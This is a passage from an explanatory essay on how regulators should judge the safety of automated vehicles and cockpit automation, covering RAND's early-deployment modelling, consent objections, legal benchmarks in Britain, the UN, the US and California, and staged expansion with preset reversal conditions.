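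EASA now wants manufacturers to prove the safety benefit of new cockpit technology on normal two-pilot flights before it considers anything else. This is a sensible way around the problem, because an alarm that detects a drowsy pilot, for example, can save lives on today's flights, and airlines can learn how often it fails while a second pilot is still there to notice.

### Early deployment and who bears the risk

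Waiting does much more harm on the roads, where human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared allowing automated cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios.

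| | Early deployment | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| First year of sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Year when the cars are about 90% better | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), deploying automated vehicles early saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and over the short term in most. But users of the model choose how fast the vehicles spread and improve, and Kalra and Groves state that it does not predict either. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a company that develops driverless vehicles, and said that this did not influence the work.

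Nearly all the benefit of automated cars comes in later years. The United States had roughly 37,000 road deaths in 2016. At that rate, automated cars that drive 1 per cent of the miles and are 10 per cent safer than human drivers would save 37 lives a year. If they drove 80 per cent of the miles and were 90 per cent safer, they would save about 26,600. The case for selling the first cars early therefore depends on the assumption that early sales bring the second situation closer.

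With that assumption, the same reasoning can justify cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. If cars that were 10 per cent more dangerous drove 1 per cent of the miles, they would kill 37 more people a year, but achieving the later safety gains a year sooner would save hundreds of times as many. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already suggested that a standard slightly below human safety might save more lives in the end.

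Koopman and Widen object that such a policy puts today's road users at greater risk for the benefit of future ones. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, and she had never agreed to take part in a test. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* similarly compares new technology to an experiment on society in which the risks and benefits fall on different people.

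Society accepts some risk of this kind. New drivers crash more often than experienced ones, and they can learn only by driving among people who have not consented to the risk. But learners start under supervision, and many places restrict when they can drive or who can ride with them. The objection about consent is strong against releasing large numbers of cars that are known to be worse than human drivers. It is much weaker when the cars make every group of road users safer from the start, because then nobody is made worse off for the sake of others. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* points out that delay in that case also has victims, and argues that people should have to justify caution as well as risk.

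A threshold of 10 per cent is also hard to verify. Detecting a 10 per cent reduction in deaths takes about 59 billion miles of driving, or more than 280 years at Waymo's present pace. A regulator could not tell a car that was 10 per cent safer from one that was 10 per cent more dangerous until long after allowing it on the road. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

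Waymo's history also suggests that the two policies were not the only options. Over its first 50 million or so driverless miles, less than 0.002 per cent of what Americans drive in a year, its crash rate was already far below that of human drivers. Waymo achieved this without selling millions of mediocre cars. Other companies may learn more slowly, but small fleets, test drivers and simulation can evidently provide much of the learning while putting far fewer people at risk.

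### What the law requires

Lawmakers have chosen different benchmarks, and they ask for different kinds of evidence.

| Rules | What the car has to achieve | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | Official assessment before use and monitoring afterwards |
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | No collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable | Audit of the maker's safety analysis, with track and road tests |
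| American federal rules | Compliance with vehicle standards and no unreasonable risk | The maker's own certification, followed by recalls if needed |
| California's 2026 rules | Readiness for each stage of testing and use | A safety case and a minimum number of test miles |

The British standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than one based on the average driver, because careful and competent drivers never drive drunk or text at the wheel. It is also harder to measure. Police records don't classify drivers by how careful they are, and nobody knows how many miles careful drivers travel. An assessor can remove crashes that involved alcohol from the benchmark, but would still have to judge how the car behaves in particular situations.

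The UN regulation, which governments adopted in 2020, makes part of that judgement calculable. For situations such as another car cutting in, it models a skilled driver with a set reaction time and braking force. If that driver could have avoided the collision, the automated car should avoid it as well. This test is clear but covers only anticipated situations, a weakness that Downer finds in all tests.

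American federal law requires no approval before a car goes on sale, so much of the safety evidence comes after the public is exposed. Under the stricter rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase requires at least 50,000 test miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

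Fifty thousand miles of driving provide very little evidence about a car's crash rate. At the human rate in the Insurance Institute's study, a car would average 0.2 crashes over that distance. A car ten times as dangerous would average two, but would still have a 13 per cent chance of having none. At first, therefore, confidence in a car's safety has to come mostly from the safety case. The new rules also require companies to report their mileage, which should eventually let outsiders calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

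### Expanding in stages

None of these laws requires statistical proof that a car will cause fewer deaths, and none could require it before large-scale use. A regulator can instead limit each expansion to what the company's evidence supports. The first stage should be small and justified mainly by the safety case. Each later stage should depend on the record so far, because evidence about common harms accumulates long before evidence about rare ones. The table applies the rule of 3 to the human rates in the Insurance Institute's study, using Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries.

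| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to rule out a worse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to the police | 4.06 | 740,000 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Fatal crash | 0.022 | 136 million |

A real fleet will have some crashes and need more miles than this. The regulator could let the fleet grow after it passes the first test, but keep it small enough to limit deaths if the cars later prove deadlier than human drivers. The regulator should also count every attempt. A car no better than human drivers has a 5 per cent chance of passing one of these tests by luck, but a company that could start again after each failure would have a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

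Evidence from one stage covers only the conditions in which the company collected it. A driving record from Phoenix is some evidence about driving in Austin, less about driving in snow, and very little about driving through freeway construction sites. The company should have to explain why its record applies to each new setting, and then start there with a few cars. After a major software update, the company should return the changed functions to an earlier stage.

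The standard may also have to rise as a fleet grows. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. One reason for a higher standard is that a faulty update could affect every car at once, and the possible damage grows with the fleet. If crashes were independent, a higher standard would be hard to justify, since a larger fleet would also replace more human drivers. A large fleet therefore needs stronger protection against shared failures, such as releasing updates to a few cars first, even if its ordinary crash rate is already very low.

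The conditions for reversing a stage of automation should be set before it begins, so that they aren't shaped by the need to excuse a failure. They might include more crashes than the company forecast, a rise in harm to any one group such as pedestrians, or a repeat of a dangerous mistake that was supposedly fixed. Reversal should need less evidence than expansion, because a regulator should not wait for a significant number of deaths before acting. California's rules now let officials limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. The state's freeway restriction on Waymo was such a reversal, and it allowed the company's service on city streets to continue.

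People can stop relying on an automated system only while they still have an alternative. California could quickly close its freeways to Waymo because the cars could use other roads and passengers had other ways to travel. An airline that had hired and trained its pilots on the assumption that one would usually be asleep could not reverse the change as quickly. If a generation grew up without learning to drive, a city could not easily take its driverless cars off the road, even if it discovered serious problems with them. People should therefore require much better evidence before giving up the ability to do a dangerous task themselves than they needed before letting a machine try it.
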